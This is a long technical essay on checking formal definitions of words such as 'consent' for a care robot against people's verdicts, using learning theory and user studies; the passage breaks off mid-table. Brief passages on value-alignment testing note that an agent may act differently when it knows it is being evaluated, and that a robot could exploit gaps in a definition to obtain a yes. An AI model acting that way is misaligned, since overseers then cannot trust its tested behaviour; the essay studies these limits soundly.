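| The robot asks an adult resident. She says yes and her answer stands. None of the other six facts holds. | consent |
| The same, except that the robot never asked and she said yes unprompted. | no consent |
| The same as the top row, except that she does not say yes. | no consent |
| The same as the top row, except that the resident is 17. | no consent |
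| The same as the top row, except that she takes her answer back. | no consent |

The top row rules out every meaning that requires any of the six extra facts. Each of the other rows changes one fact and shows that consent requires it. Goldman and Kearns prove that no smaller set of scenarios is enough. If the designers leave out the scenario with the 17-year-old, for example, the judges' answers fit G1 equally well with and without its age condition. In general, a definition with r conditions needs r + 1 scenarios, or one fewer if it uses every fact in the model.

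The world model needs a small change to allow a scenario in which she says yes without being asked. If the designers insist that a yes can only answer a question, that scenario is impossible, and "the robot asked" adds no information to "she said yes".

G1 would probably fail on the top row. Most people would say that a resident has not consented if she is sedated, does not know what the video is for, and has a relative pressing her to agree. But the designers cannot learn from that verdict which of the six facts is missing from the formula. To find out, they can start with a scenario in which all ten facts hold and remove one fact at a time. If the judge stops calling it consent, the removed fact is necessary. Ten scenarios are enough to identify any of the 1,024 meanings, but nine are not always enough, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations.

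### How much depends on the assumption

Some facts might count against consent instead of for it. A relative's presence, for instance, could reassure Mrs Hall or intimidate her. Goldman and Kearns show that if the meaning may require some facts to be false, a definition with four conditions needs six scenarios. The extra one is a second case of consent, in which every fact that should not matter has the opposite value from the one it had in the first.

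A weaker assumption is that adding a fact never turns consent into non-consent. This allows for alternatives, such as a spoken yes or a signature. Five scenarios can still confirm a four-condition definition if the designers keep the six extra facts true in the four negative scenarios. If a judge sees consent when only the four required facts hold, adding others cannot undo it, which settles the 64 states where all four hold. If a judge sees no consent when every fact but adulthood holds, removing more facts cannot create it. The same reasoning applies to the other three negative scenarios, and together the four settle the remaining 960 states.

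Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2017), in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*, call these boundary states extremal points. Definitions with a different structure can have many more. If consent meant "at least five of the ten facts are true", the designers would have to test all 252 states with exactly five true facts and all 210 with exactly four, 462 in total. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially even for formulas of modest size in which making another fact true never stops the definition from being met.

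If the designers make no assumptions, they need verdicts on all 1,024 states. For any state they skip, another rule agrees with the grounding on every state except that one. Verdicts on 300 different states would leave 2⁷²⁴ rules that fit equally well.

The designers therefore need a reason to believe the assumption, because the result depends mostly on it. A statute or a care home's policy can provide one if it lists the conditions for consent, because the list fixes the rule's structure. The verdicts then show whether people accept that rule. An everyday word has no such list, and Mrs Hall's unprompted "Show my daughter the roses!" suggests that the ordinary meaning of consent contains at least one "or".

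An overlooked "or" can produce an unsafe definition. Suppose people accept either a spoken yes or a signed form as consent. If the designers remove just one of these from the full state, the judge still sees consent because the other remains. The designers conclude that neither is necessary, so they write a definition that counts someone who neither spoke nor signed as having consented. Removing the facts in pairs would expose this mistake but require 45 more scenarios, and it could still miss a case with three alternatives.

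The assumption that facts only help is easier to defend, though it has exceptions too. Asking someone usually makes their consent more genuine, but asking for the fifth time in one evening looks like pressure. The designers could preserve the assumption by rewording the fact as "the robot asked her without pestering her", but somebody would then have to decide what counts as pestering.

For a permission, the designers only need to check that the definition doesn't include cases it shouldn't. If making another fact true never removes consent, the scenario in the top row of the table is enough, because a judge who sees consent there must also see it in all 64 states where G1 is true. It is also the hardest scenario for a definition to pass, so designers who have time for only one should probably use this one.

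### Asking whether the whole definition is right

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) distinguishes two kinds of question for a person who knows a concept. A *membership query* asks whether the concept applies to a particular case. An *equivalence query* presents a complete definition and asks whether it is right and, if not, for a counterexample. In Angluin's poker example, the proposed definition is that one hand beats another if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The counterexample is a pair of twos, which fits the definition but loses to a pair of jacks.

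A lay judge can answer membership queries, which ask whether a particular scenario counts as "consent". To answer an equivalence query about G1, she would have to compare the formula with her own sense of "consent" in every possible state. Angluin doubts that even an expert would answer equivalence queries correctly and suggests testing random cases instead. If the judge's answers in those cases all match the definition, the designers proceed as if she had answered yes to the equivalence query.

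The rule of three has to be made stricter when designers revise the definition after every counterexample, because each revision gives a bad definition another chance to pass by luck. Each new version therefore needs a longer run of fresh scenarios without a counterexample. One way to keep the total risk below 5% is to allow a 2.5% chance that a bad first version passes, and to halve that chance for each later version. To show an error rate below 1%, the first version then needs about 370 verdicts without a counterexample, the second 440 and the third 510.

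Equivalence queries would be useful if somebody could answer them. Suppose there are three ways to consent, each requiring several of the ten facts, and adding a fact never undoes consent. Angluin's method finds the exact meaning with at most four equivalence queries and 30 membership queries. It starts with a definition under which nothing counts as consent. Each counterexample is a case of consent that the definition misses, such as Mrs Hall and the roses. The designers remove one fact at a time from the case and put it back if the judge no longer sees consent. The remaining facts are one complete way to consent, which the designers add to the definition.

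Angluin proves that if the answer to a wrong definition is only "no", without a counterexample, identifying the meaning can take at least 1,023 queries in a model with 20 variables. An ethics board that rejects a definition of consent without naming a case the definition gets wrong therefore gives the designers very little information for correcting it.

### Testing an agent's values with a few questions

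Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to robots in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a short "driver's test" that would show whether any given robot has the same values as a human. The robot answers the questions, and the human's preferences determine which answers are right.

They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses the actions that maximise its reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the human share, so R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w gives their weights. Suppose that in some state the human considers action a best and action b worse. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the total amounts of each feature to expect after each action, with later amounts discounted. The robot, whose weights are w′, agrees with the human about this choice if

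w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.

Each comparison excludes part of the space of possible weights. If the robot's weights satisfy every comparison between a best action and a worse one, anything optimal under those weights is also optimal for the human. Many of the comparisons are redundant, and an algorithm can remove them without weakening the test.

In one example, a robot crosses a grid. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses one point for an ordinary square and 50 for water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot: whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water. The assumption about rewards makes this possible, much as the assumption about conjunctions did for the five consent scenarios.

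Brown and colleagues then tried a driving simulation in which the test generator was not given the human's weights and inferred them from preferences between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of these needed only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot that used the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned robots, so guessing would score about 50%. To decide which robots were aligned, they looked at one trajectory for each and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They describe this procedure as unjustified because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches. The 72% is therefore weak evidence about how such tests would work with people.

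No finite number of observations can prove exact alignment if the tester can only watch the actions of a robot that need not be rational. For example, a robot that chooses correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent questions. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds that an agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is being evaluated. A grounding avoids both problems because a formula always returns the same answer for the same state, but people's verdicts are less dependable.

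### When judges make mistakes

A single wrong verdict can ruin a teaching set, since every scenario in it is necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that each judge is wrong 10% of the time and that the errors are independent. With one judge per scenario, the chance that every verdict in a five-scenario set is right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The real error rate depends on the task and the judges.

The designers can ask three judges about each scenario and take the majority answer. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

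- 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972
- 0.972⁵ ≈ 0.87

Fifteen verdicts raise the chance of a correct result from 59% to 87%. Five judges per scenario, or 25 verdicts in total, raise it to about 96%. That is still far fewer verdicts than testing hundreds of random scenarios would require.

In random testing, judges' errors produce false counterexamples. With a 10% error rate, 300 scenarios will produce about 30 of them even if the grounding is perfect, so the rule of three, which requires a run with no counterexamples, can almost never be applied. Taking the majority verdict of three judges still leaves about eight. The designers can show each apparent counterexample to more judges, but they have no reason to recheck scenarios on which the judge and the formula agree, and some of those agreements will also be mistakes. If judges overlook 10% of real faults and their errors are independent, 300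 scenarios are only as informative as 270, which raises the bound only slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

Judges often share a mistaken belief. Suppose 70% of them believe that a son may consent on behalf of his elderly mother, Mrs Hall, but the law where she lives doesn't allow it. If her son agrees for her in a scenario, a single judge will be wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84% of the time. Adding judges makes a wrong result more likely here because it increases the chance that the more common answer wins the vote.

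An average error rate can hide this. If judges err 70% of the time on one scenario out of ten and about 3% of the time on the other nine, the average is about 10%, and the designers cannot tell from it that one of their ten results is probably wrong.

Judges can be wrong about facts, such as who has legal authority or what a sedative does to a person, however many of them agree. The designers can check these beliefs with separate questions and recruit people with different experience, such as nurses and residents as well as relatives. But if most people use "consent" more broadly than the designers do, calling this an error assumes that the designers' usage is correct, and counting judgments cannot settle whose usage should prevail.

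### Facts that the model leaves out

Even if every judge gave correct verdicts, those verdicts could not repair a grounding whose world model lacks a relevant fact. For example, the original five-variable model represents an honest request from Mrs Hall's son and his deceptive request for footage to show a buyer as the same world state.

Let r₁ be the honest request and r₂ the deceptive one, and let m(r) be the world state that represents situation r. Since m(r₁) = m(r₂), G(m(r₁)) = G(m(r₂)) for every grounding G. If people say that she consented in r₁ but not in r₂, every grounding is wrong about one of them. This is true of all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) groundings that can be defined on the 32 states of the five variables, so searching for a better formula would not help.

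The size of the unavoidable error depends on how common the two situations are. If 5% of the requests in that state are deceptive, even the best grounding is wrong for 5% of the requests there. The designers could remove the false inclusion by making the grounding false in that state, but the robot could then never send a video, because G2, the definition that also requires capability, is true only there. The useful repair is to add a variable for what Mrs Hall believes the video is for.

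Brown and colleagues face the same difficulty, and they say their biggest assumption is that the human and robot share the same features. They say newer methods let a robot detect when its features cannot explain a person's input and ask for examples of what is missing. They also argue that a test with imperfect features can be a useful approximation. That may be enough for choosing between two driving styles, but a robot that benefits from getting a yes could come to rely on the situations that the approximation gets wrong.

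Split or unsure verdicts can be a sign that a scenario is missing a variable. If the scenario does not say why the son wants the video, some judges may imagine an innocent reason and others a suspicious one, and their verdicts will split. Others will answer "unsure" or "it depends". With 20 judges and an independent error rate of 10%, two dissenting verdicts would be normal, but six or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so a split that large suggests a cause other than carelessness. The designers can then write versions of the scenario that state different purposes. If each version gets a nearly unanimous verdict and the verdicts differ, they have found the missing variable.

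To write those versions, the designers first need to suspect that the purpose matters. They can't learn this from a yes or no, but a judge who writes "It depends what he wants it for" has practically named the variable. Free-text answers also give the judges' reasons, which the designers need to distinguish a missing fact from a disagreement about what the word means.

Some missing variables don't show up in the verdicts. If all 20 judges assume the son is affectionate, they will agree that Mrs Hall consented, and the formula will give the same answer. The designers would learn more if they also asked each judge, after the verdict, "What did you assume the video was for?"

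## Controlled experiments on reading definitions and judging examples

The calculations above assumed that a lay judge is wrong 10% of the time. Measuring the real error rate requires tasks with a known right answer, so most of the relevant experiments use games, text patterns and access rules instead of words like "consent". Some also test whether scenarios are needed, since designers could instead show people the formula and ask if it is right.

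### People who check the formula itself

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true during particular periods. Some participants were members of the public and others came from formal-methods research groups. Each rule constrained the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by bringing a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never move.

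Participants saw a starting position and a rule, and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, no plan can obey the rule, or some plan that obeys the rule loses. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They liked the English best, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

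Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a similar game with 55 participants and only two answers, that the rule guarantees a win (valid) or that it allows a loss (invalid). A control group just read the rule and the map. Two other groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They needed three paths that obeyed the rule and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked that each path obeyed the rule.

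The control group got 62% right, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The overall average of 65% was only 15 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The earlier study's average of 45% was only 12 points above its own guessing rate. Both studies used rules much simpler than any a household robot would need.

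### Approval bias

Participants in the first study usually judged valid rules correctly, but they usually mistook rules that allowed blue to lose for valid ones. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. That is a poor way to check a safety rule, because a single losing plan makes the rule invalid.

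The bias may be weaker when people judge single cases. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. These participants, who all had some training in the logic, were more accurate than those in the capture-the-flag study. But in one of the three rounds, their accuracy on runs that broke the formula was not significantly above 50%.

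Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so it is unclear how general the bias is. The paths their participants drew suggest how it could arise. People who wrongly approved an invalid rule had usually drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but found only winning paths and missed the losing one. People who correctly rejected an invalid rule were less likely to have drawn a path that obeyed it. Some of them probably reached the right answer by drawing a losing path that the rule forbade.

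Similarly, a person who reads G1 in English can think of Mrs Hall agreeing over breakfast and approve the definition without looking for the case where someone says yes while sedated.

Approval bias could also affect verdicts on scenarios. If judges lean towards yes when asked "Did Mrs Hall consent?", the designers will miss false inclusions, where the definition wrongly counts a case as consent. These mistakes are dangerous because they permit the robot to act without consent. The designers could instead ask half of the judges "Did the robot film her without her consent?" and compare the answers. Neither study tested this change of wording.

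Siu and colleagues recommend letting people choose among several specifications instead of approving one, and showing example runs alongside the specifications. PICK, the tool by Prasad and colleagues that generates distinguishing scenarios, does both.

### How PICK turns a verdict into votes

A PICK user accepts a scenario, rejects it, or marks it as unsure. Each verdict counts for or against every candidate formula, not just the two that produced the scenario:

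- If the user accepts a scenario, every candidate that includes it gets an upvote and every candidate that excludes it gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects a scenario, every candidate that includes it gets a downvote. The others get nothing.
- If the user is unsure, no candidate gets a vote.

Rejections produce no upvotes, so that a formula cannot win merely because the user disliked everything else. PICK eliminates a candidate formula after two downvotes. A candidate needs at least one upvote to win, and in the experiments it needed four upvotes.

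A third candidate, G3, shows how this works for consent. It is the same as G2 except that nobody needs to have asked Mrs Hall. We assume that the world model allows her to say yes unprompted.

| Scenario | Verdict | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked under sedation, she murmurs yes | reject | downvote | – | – |
| Nobody asks, and she calls out "Show my daughter the roses!" | accept | downvote | downvote | upvote |
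| Asked while alert, she says yes | accept | upvote | upvote | upvote |

After these verdicts G1 is out, with two downvotes. G2 has one downvote and survives until the user accepts another unprompted yes.

Requiring a second downvote protects against careless answers. In early trials, one downvote eliminated a candidate formula, and large shares of the participants eliminated all of them. Raising the threshold to two reduced those shares by an average of 27%.

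A short calculation shows why one downvote is too strict. Whenever the user gives a wrong verdict, the correct formula gets a downvote. Suppose that verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, independently, and the user judges ten scenarios:

- With a threshold of one, the correct formula survives only if all ten verdicts are right: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.
- With a threshold of two, it also survives a single mistake: 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 74%.

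When two candidates differ on only one scenario, a second downvote is impossible, so PICK lowers the threshold to the number of scenarios that exist. G1 and G2, for example, differ in only one state. With a grounding, though, the designers can write several vignettes for that state and ask for a verdict on each, which keeps the protection against a single careless answer.

### What judging examples added

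Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. All of them said they had programming experience, so they were not quite lay judges.

The first experiment used regular expressions, which are formulas that describe patterns in text, such as a valid date. A control group read a description and picked the matching formula from a list of four. They could also answer that none was correct. Two other groups judged example strings with PICK, one with the formulas visible and one with them hidden. Another experiment used access-control policies, which state who may do what with which file or device. Each group had 50 people. The table shows how many reached the right result:

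| Task | Chose from a list | Judged examples, formulas visible | Judged examples, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct formula in the list) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

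The biggest gains came on the first kind of word pattern and on dates. The word pattern was described as words with a b in every even position. Nineteen of the 50 people in the control group chose a formula that looks right but matches only words of even length. The single example "aba" exposes the mistake, because it fits the description but the formula rejects it. Even among the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions, none solved both the word pattern and the dates.

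Examples made no significant difference for variable names, and the result for times is ambiguous. Prasad and colleagues describe the groups as similar, but they report p = 0.024 for the group with hidden formulas against the control group. They made a dozen such comparisons for regular expressions, so one p-value that low could well be due to chance.

Seeing the formulas did not significantly help or hurt in any of the seven tasks. This is encouraging for checks with non-experts, who would learn little from a formula anyway.

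### When none of the candidates is right

The date task matters most for a definition of consent, because designers can't be sure that any of their candidate definitions is correct. All four date formulas were wrong, and the participants did not know this. In the control group, 32 of 50 people chose a wrong formula and 13 recognised that none was right. About two thirds of those who judged examples eliminated all four.

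In the access-control experiment, one candidate was always correct, yet people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate. PICK users' success on dates could therefore come partly from a tendency to eliminate everything, rather than from spotting the faults. Prasad and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance or test its significance.

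Having no definition is usually better than having a subtly wrong one, especially for a safety rule, because the designers then know they have to go back to their description. PICK keeps the earlier verdicts and applies them to the next batch of candidates, so the users' work is not lost.

Dates were also an easier case than consent would be, because the wrong date formulas disagreed with one another and scenarios drawn from those disagreements revealed faults. If all the candidate formulas for "consent" leave out the purpose of the video, no scenario built from their disagreements will mention it, so even a careful judge may approve a formula that allows a deceptive request.

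### From access rules to consent

Access control is the closest of these tasks to Mrs Hall's robot, because the rule takes a set of facts and either permits or forbids an action. In one policy, faculty, students and teaching assistants have different rights to view and grade assignments, and one person can be both a student and a teaching assistant. The researchers made three wrong candidates for each policy: one that permitted too much, one that permitted too little, and one that did both.

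Both groups that judged examples did significantly better than the control group on the accounts policy. On the grades policy only the group with visible formulas did, and on the servers policy neither did. All six differences favoured examples, by 14 to 30 percentage points. The method therefore probably helps here, but with groups of 50 the size of the benefit is uncertain. People in the control group who chose wrongly seemed to prefer the policies that were simply too wide or too narrow. A policy that is too wide corresponds to a grounding with false inclusions.

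In a third experiment, participants who were not assumed to know temporal logic judged whether sequences of coloured lights matched descriptions such as "red is on in exactly one state". Using PICK, they reached the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic did so 43% and 44% of the time on the same descriptions. The comparison favours PICK, because the trained participants had to write a formula, while the novices only had to narrow down a list that included the right one. When the tasks were analysed individually, only the "exactly one state" task showed a significant advantage. The results still suggest that people who cannot write a formula can help to select one.

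Participants who succeeded typically needed 8 verdicts for three candidates, 16 for seven and 14 for nine. These numbers allow a rough check on the assumed error rate. If a person gives 14 verdicts with a 10% error rate, and two mistakes eliminate the right formula, the formula survives about 58% of the time. The novices achieved a similar 56%, so 10% is a plausible error rate for simple, well-described tasks.

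It may be too low for consent, or not even meaningful. The participants in these experiments had a written description to apply, and the researchers marked their answers against a key. People judging whether Mrs Hall consented have only their own understanding of the word. If they disagree with a formula about consent, the formula may need correcting, whereas disagreeing with a formula about times of day is a mistake.

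### Multiple choice instead of labels

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue against asking people to label concrete examples. Their tool, Socrates, instead asks multiple-choice questions to find out which of many candidate programs a user wants.

Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She has edited one photo as an example, but several programs fit it. One blurs everybody who isn't Alice, another everybody who isn't smiling, and a third everybody who isn't blonde. Socrates describes an imaginary photo of a blonde, smiling Alice, a smiling person who isn't blonde, and a blonde person who isn't smiling. It asks who should stay unblurred, and each answer rules out some programs.

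Barnaby and colleagues compared these questions with labelling tasks in a study of 18 computer-science students:

| Kind of task | Multiple choice correct | Labelling correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All tasks | 88.5% | 64.1% |

Labelling in this study was often much harder than saying yes or no, so this result may count less against a check that relies on verdicts about cases. For tables, the students had to type out the whole result, which took them 99 seconds on average, compared with 61 for a multiple-choice question.

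However, typing does not explain the difference in accuracy, since tables had the smallest gap of the four kinds of task. The largest gaps were in the two image tasks, where students misidentified or overlooked objects. The harder part seems to have been finding the relevant details in a crowded picture. A short vignette mostly avoids this problem because it states those details, but an animation of Mrs Hall's living room might not.

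Guessing also accounts for a little of the gap. A student who guesses among four answers is right 25% of the time, but is very unlikely to type a correct table by luck. If students either knew the answer or guessed among four, a score of 88.5% means they knew it about 85% of the time, which is still far above 64.1%.

The question about Alice's photo is much like a vignette, because it briefly describes one concrete situation and offers a short list of outcomes. The study therefore supports using brief written cases with few possible answers. It doesn't show that people judge general statements better than cases, and the capture-the-flag experiments suggest that they don't.

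Multiple-choice questions could still help the robot's designers. They could ask whether the robot should send the video, wait until Mrs Hall is alert and ask her again, or delete it, instead of asking only whether she consented under sedation. The designers would learn more about what people want. But the answers would no longer be judgments about the word "consent", since a judge might think that Mrs Hall consented and still prefer the robot to wait.

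Socrates found the right program in all 157 benchmark tasks, but a simulated user answered its questions without error. With real people, one wrong answer would eliminate the right program, because Socrates discards every program that conflicts with an answer. A typical task takes about four questions. If people answer each correctly 88.5% of the time and their errors are independent, they would get all four right only 61% of the time. Requiring a second downvote, as PICK does, would probably help here too.

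### Examples that teach the right lesson

After a judge finds a counterexample, the designers still have to work out what is wrong with the formula, and the choice of example affects what they conclude. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) studied this with about 60 university students learning Alloy, the language for exploring software designs.

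The students wrote a scheme for freeing computer memory. The scheme fails when items in memory refer to each other in a circle, so the students had to add a rule forbidding such circles. One group saw the smallest possible counterexamples, which drew attention to items that refer to themselves. The other group saw the largest ones, which contained circles of several lengths.

Neither small nor large counterexamples worked well. 28 of the 35 students given small counterexamples gave up and switched back to Alloy's ordinary output, as did 10 of the 25 given large ones. Of the 7 who stayed with small counterexamples, 3 found the right rule, which forbids all circles, and 3 forbade only self-reference. Of the 15 who stayed with large ones, 2 found the right rule and 5 forbade only self-reference. Danas and colleagues suspect that the drawings were partly to blame, because a loop from an item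 to itself stands out and a longer circle doesn't.

Too many students dropped out for the experiment to show which kind of counterexample is better. But the students' most recognisable mistake was to fix only the example they were shown and not the general fault. A designer who learns that a sedated person's yes is not consent could easily make the same mistake by adding "not sedated" to G1. The new definition would give the right answer for that scenario but still count a yes from somebody delirious with fever as consent. Designers should test every repair on new scenarios where the same problem has a different cause.

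A second exercise suggests that a minimal explanation is not always the best one. A set of rules accidentally excluded a cat called Kitty Bacon from his own fan club. Alloy highlighted the rules responsible, and 28 students saw a fuller set of highlights than the other 35. Of the students who saw the fuller set, 79% chose the right repair, compared with 66% of the others. Only one student with the fuller set chose a repair that damaged another part of the model, compared with six with the narrower set. Danas and colleagues think the additional highlight led students to consider the model as a whole. The groups were small, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, which reports several crowd-sourced studies, similarly found that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and hurt in others.

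Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, looked at examples that break a rule. Participants studied pictures and tried to work out the hidden rules. In one puzzle about imaginary creatures, the rules were that exactly two creatures must be eating and that each creature may sing to only one other. Some participants saw only pictures that obeyed the rules, and others also saw pictures that broke them.

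Showing several rule-abiding pictures at once made no apparent difference. Pictures that broke the rules helped somewhat in all three puzzles, though the best arrangement varied. When participants thought aloud, they would guess which rule a bad picture broke and then check that no good picture broke it. A larger puzzle had too many possible rules to guess from, and people made progress mainly when they saw a good and a bad picture that differed in a carefully chosen way.

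Designers could use such pairs to explain a grounding to people who can't read it. A care home's residents could look at cases that count as consent under G2 alongside near misses that don't, and say in their own words what the rule seems to be. If nobody mentions that the robot has to ask first, the designers haven't conveyed that condition.

Showing scenarios in pairs may be riskier when collecting verdicts. PICK shows two scenarios at a time because contrast helps people notice differences. But a judge who reads about an alert Mrs Hall and then a sedated one can easily tell that the designers are interested in Mrs Hall's capability, and may give it more weight than she otherwise would. In an experiment with an answer key, researchers can tell whether this improves accuracy. "Consent" has no answer key, but the designers could show pairs to half of the judges and single scenarios to the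 other half to test whether the format influences their verdicts.

### Fairness, a word with no answer key

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tested which formal definition of fairness best fits the judgments of ordinary people. Researchers have proposed several such definitions for software that makes predictions about people, and in general no software can satisfy all of them at once.

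An invented example shows how a test can distinguish two of these definitions. A court uses software to label defendants as high or low risk. *Demographic parity* requires the software to label the same share of each group as high risk. *Error parity* requires it to be wrong equally often about each group. Suppose the defendants are five women, one of whom will reoffend, and five men, three of whom will.

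| | Women labelled high risk | Men labelled high risk | Errors about women | Errors about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program P labels exactly those who will reoffend | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Program Q also labels two women who will not | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 | 0 |

Under demographic parity, P is unfair and Q is fair, and under error parity the reverse is true. This makes it a distinguishing scenario for two groundings of "fair", since judging P more discriminatory is evidence for demographic parity and judging Q more discriminatory is evidence for error parity.

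The experiment was adaptive, so each participant's earlier answers determined the next test. This saves time because the researchers can skip tests on which all the remaining definitions agree. It can also allow for mistakes without eliminating any definition. Suppose the two definitions start out equally likely, and people answer in line with their own idea of fairness 80% of the time. By Bayes's rule, one answer in favour of demographic parity raises its probability from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. A later answer against it would lower it back to 80%.

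Demographic parity, the simplest of the definitions, matched people's choices best for predictions of both criminal risk and skin-cancer risk. It still matched best when the researchers explained the other definitions to participants and made them easier to apply. They did this to test whether the result arose because counting labels takes less effort than comparing error rates.

The result shows which definition on the list fits people's choices best, but even that definition may fit them poorly. In the invented example, demographic parity ranks a program that wrongly labels two women above one that makes no mistakes, and many people who usually choose in line with demographic parity might object to that. Popularity also doesn't make a definition right, because a court could have good legal reasons to require error parity whatever most people think.

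Designers could run the same kind of test on "consent" and estimate which grounding best fits each judge's verdicts. If half of the judges fit G2 and half fit G3, they disagree about whether somebody has to ask, and averaging their verdicts would hide that disagreement. The designers should also count the judges whose verdicts fit none of the candidate groundings, because those judges may be relying on a fact that none of the formulas contains.

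## Case studies and tools in requirements engineering

Most of the experiments so far gave people a short task with a known answer. Designers of railways and care robots have longer specifications and no known answers to check them against, so some use tools that help lawyers, doctors or signalling engineers find mistakes in a formal model. These tools already do much of this checking, but they mostly don't test what individual words mean.

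### Running a model in front of an expert

Verification establishes that a model has a certain property, and validation establishes whether it describes the system people have in mind. Snook, Hoang and colleagues argue in *Domain-Specific Scenarios for Refinement-based Methods* that a formal model needs both, and that experts in the application should help validate it even if they know nothing about formal modelling. They use *animation*, in which a program runs the model step by step so that people can see whether it behaves as it should.

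One of their examples is a European specification for railway control that divides a track into short sections. A proof might show that no train gets full permission to enter a section that is not "free". But the specification defines "free" more strictly than everyday speech does. A section is free only if the trackside system can rule out any train being on it. If the system can't, for example after a train loses radio contact, the section may be "unknown". If one train is there and a second might be, it is "ambiguous". A proof cannot show whether these definitions suit real trains, so somebody who knows railways has to judge them.

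The model is written in Event-B, a language that describes a system as variables and events. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen, and an action, which changes the variables. An expert's scenario has three parts, as in "*given* that Train 1 is standing in section 11 without a radio connection, *when* it connects and reports its position, *then* section 11 is ambiguous." The program ProB runs the scenario's events on the model. If a guard blocks one of them, or the run ends in a different state from the one in the scenario, the model does not match the scenario.

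Writing a scenario this precisely can expose gaps in the English. The railway specification says that a train "moves" to the next section. Because a train can be in two sections at once, Snook and colleagues had to split this into three events: the train's front enters the new section, its rear leaves the old one, and the train reports its new position. Without the report, the control system would not register that the train had moved.

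Their other example is a secure room with a door that unlocks only for authorised people. While trying to prove this property, the modellers found that they had to assume nobody slips in behind someone else. By running scenarios, they also found that the door could lock again before the person had time to open it. A door that nobody can open keeps out every intruder, so a proof of security would not reveal this fault. Similarly, a proof that the robot films only with consent would not reveal that the definition of consent is never met.

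Snook and colleagues also write scenarios for things that must not happen, such as a thief entering with a stolen card, and check that the model blocks the event. In the check on groundings, a solver usually generates the scenario and a person judges it. In Snook and colleagues' method, a person writes the scenario, including the right outcome, and the model has to reproduce it. Writing scenarios by hand helps when the model lacks a relevant fact. An expert who wants to write "the son lies about the purpose of the video" will find that the model can't express it, whereas a solver would never produce that case. However, the paper argues from examples, and the modellers themselves found the faults it describes. It is therefore better evidence that animation is practical than that outside experts catch many mistakes with it.

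### Rules that lawyers and ethicists can write

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, worked on systems much closer to Mrs Hall's robot. They use a small language for rules about social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, abbreviated to SLEEC. A typical rule for a robot that helps people to dress is:

**when** OpenCurtainRequest **then** OpenCurtain **within** 30 minutes **unless** underDressed

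A rule set starts with declarations of its *events* and *measures*. An event happens at an instant, like a request or the opening of a curtain, and its name starts with a capital letter. A measure is information that the system can supply at any moment, such as whether the user is underdressed or how serious an emergency is. Its value can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale. The "unless" part of a rule is a *defeater*, which cancels the response or replaces it with another. A rule can also contain an "otherwise" part, which specifies what to do if the first response doesn't happen in time.

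Individual rules are easy to read, but their combined effect is not. Feng and colleagues built a method called N-Check that translates the rules into logic and has a solver look for particular runs of the system, where a run is a sequence of events with the values of the measures at each point:

| Problem | The solver looks for a run that … | The problem exists if |
|---|---|---|
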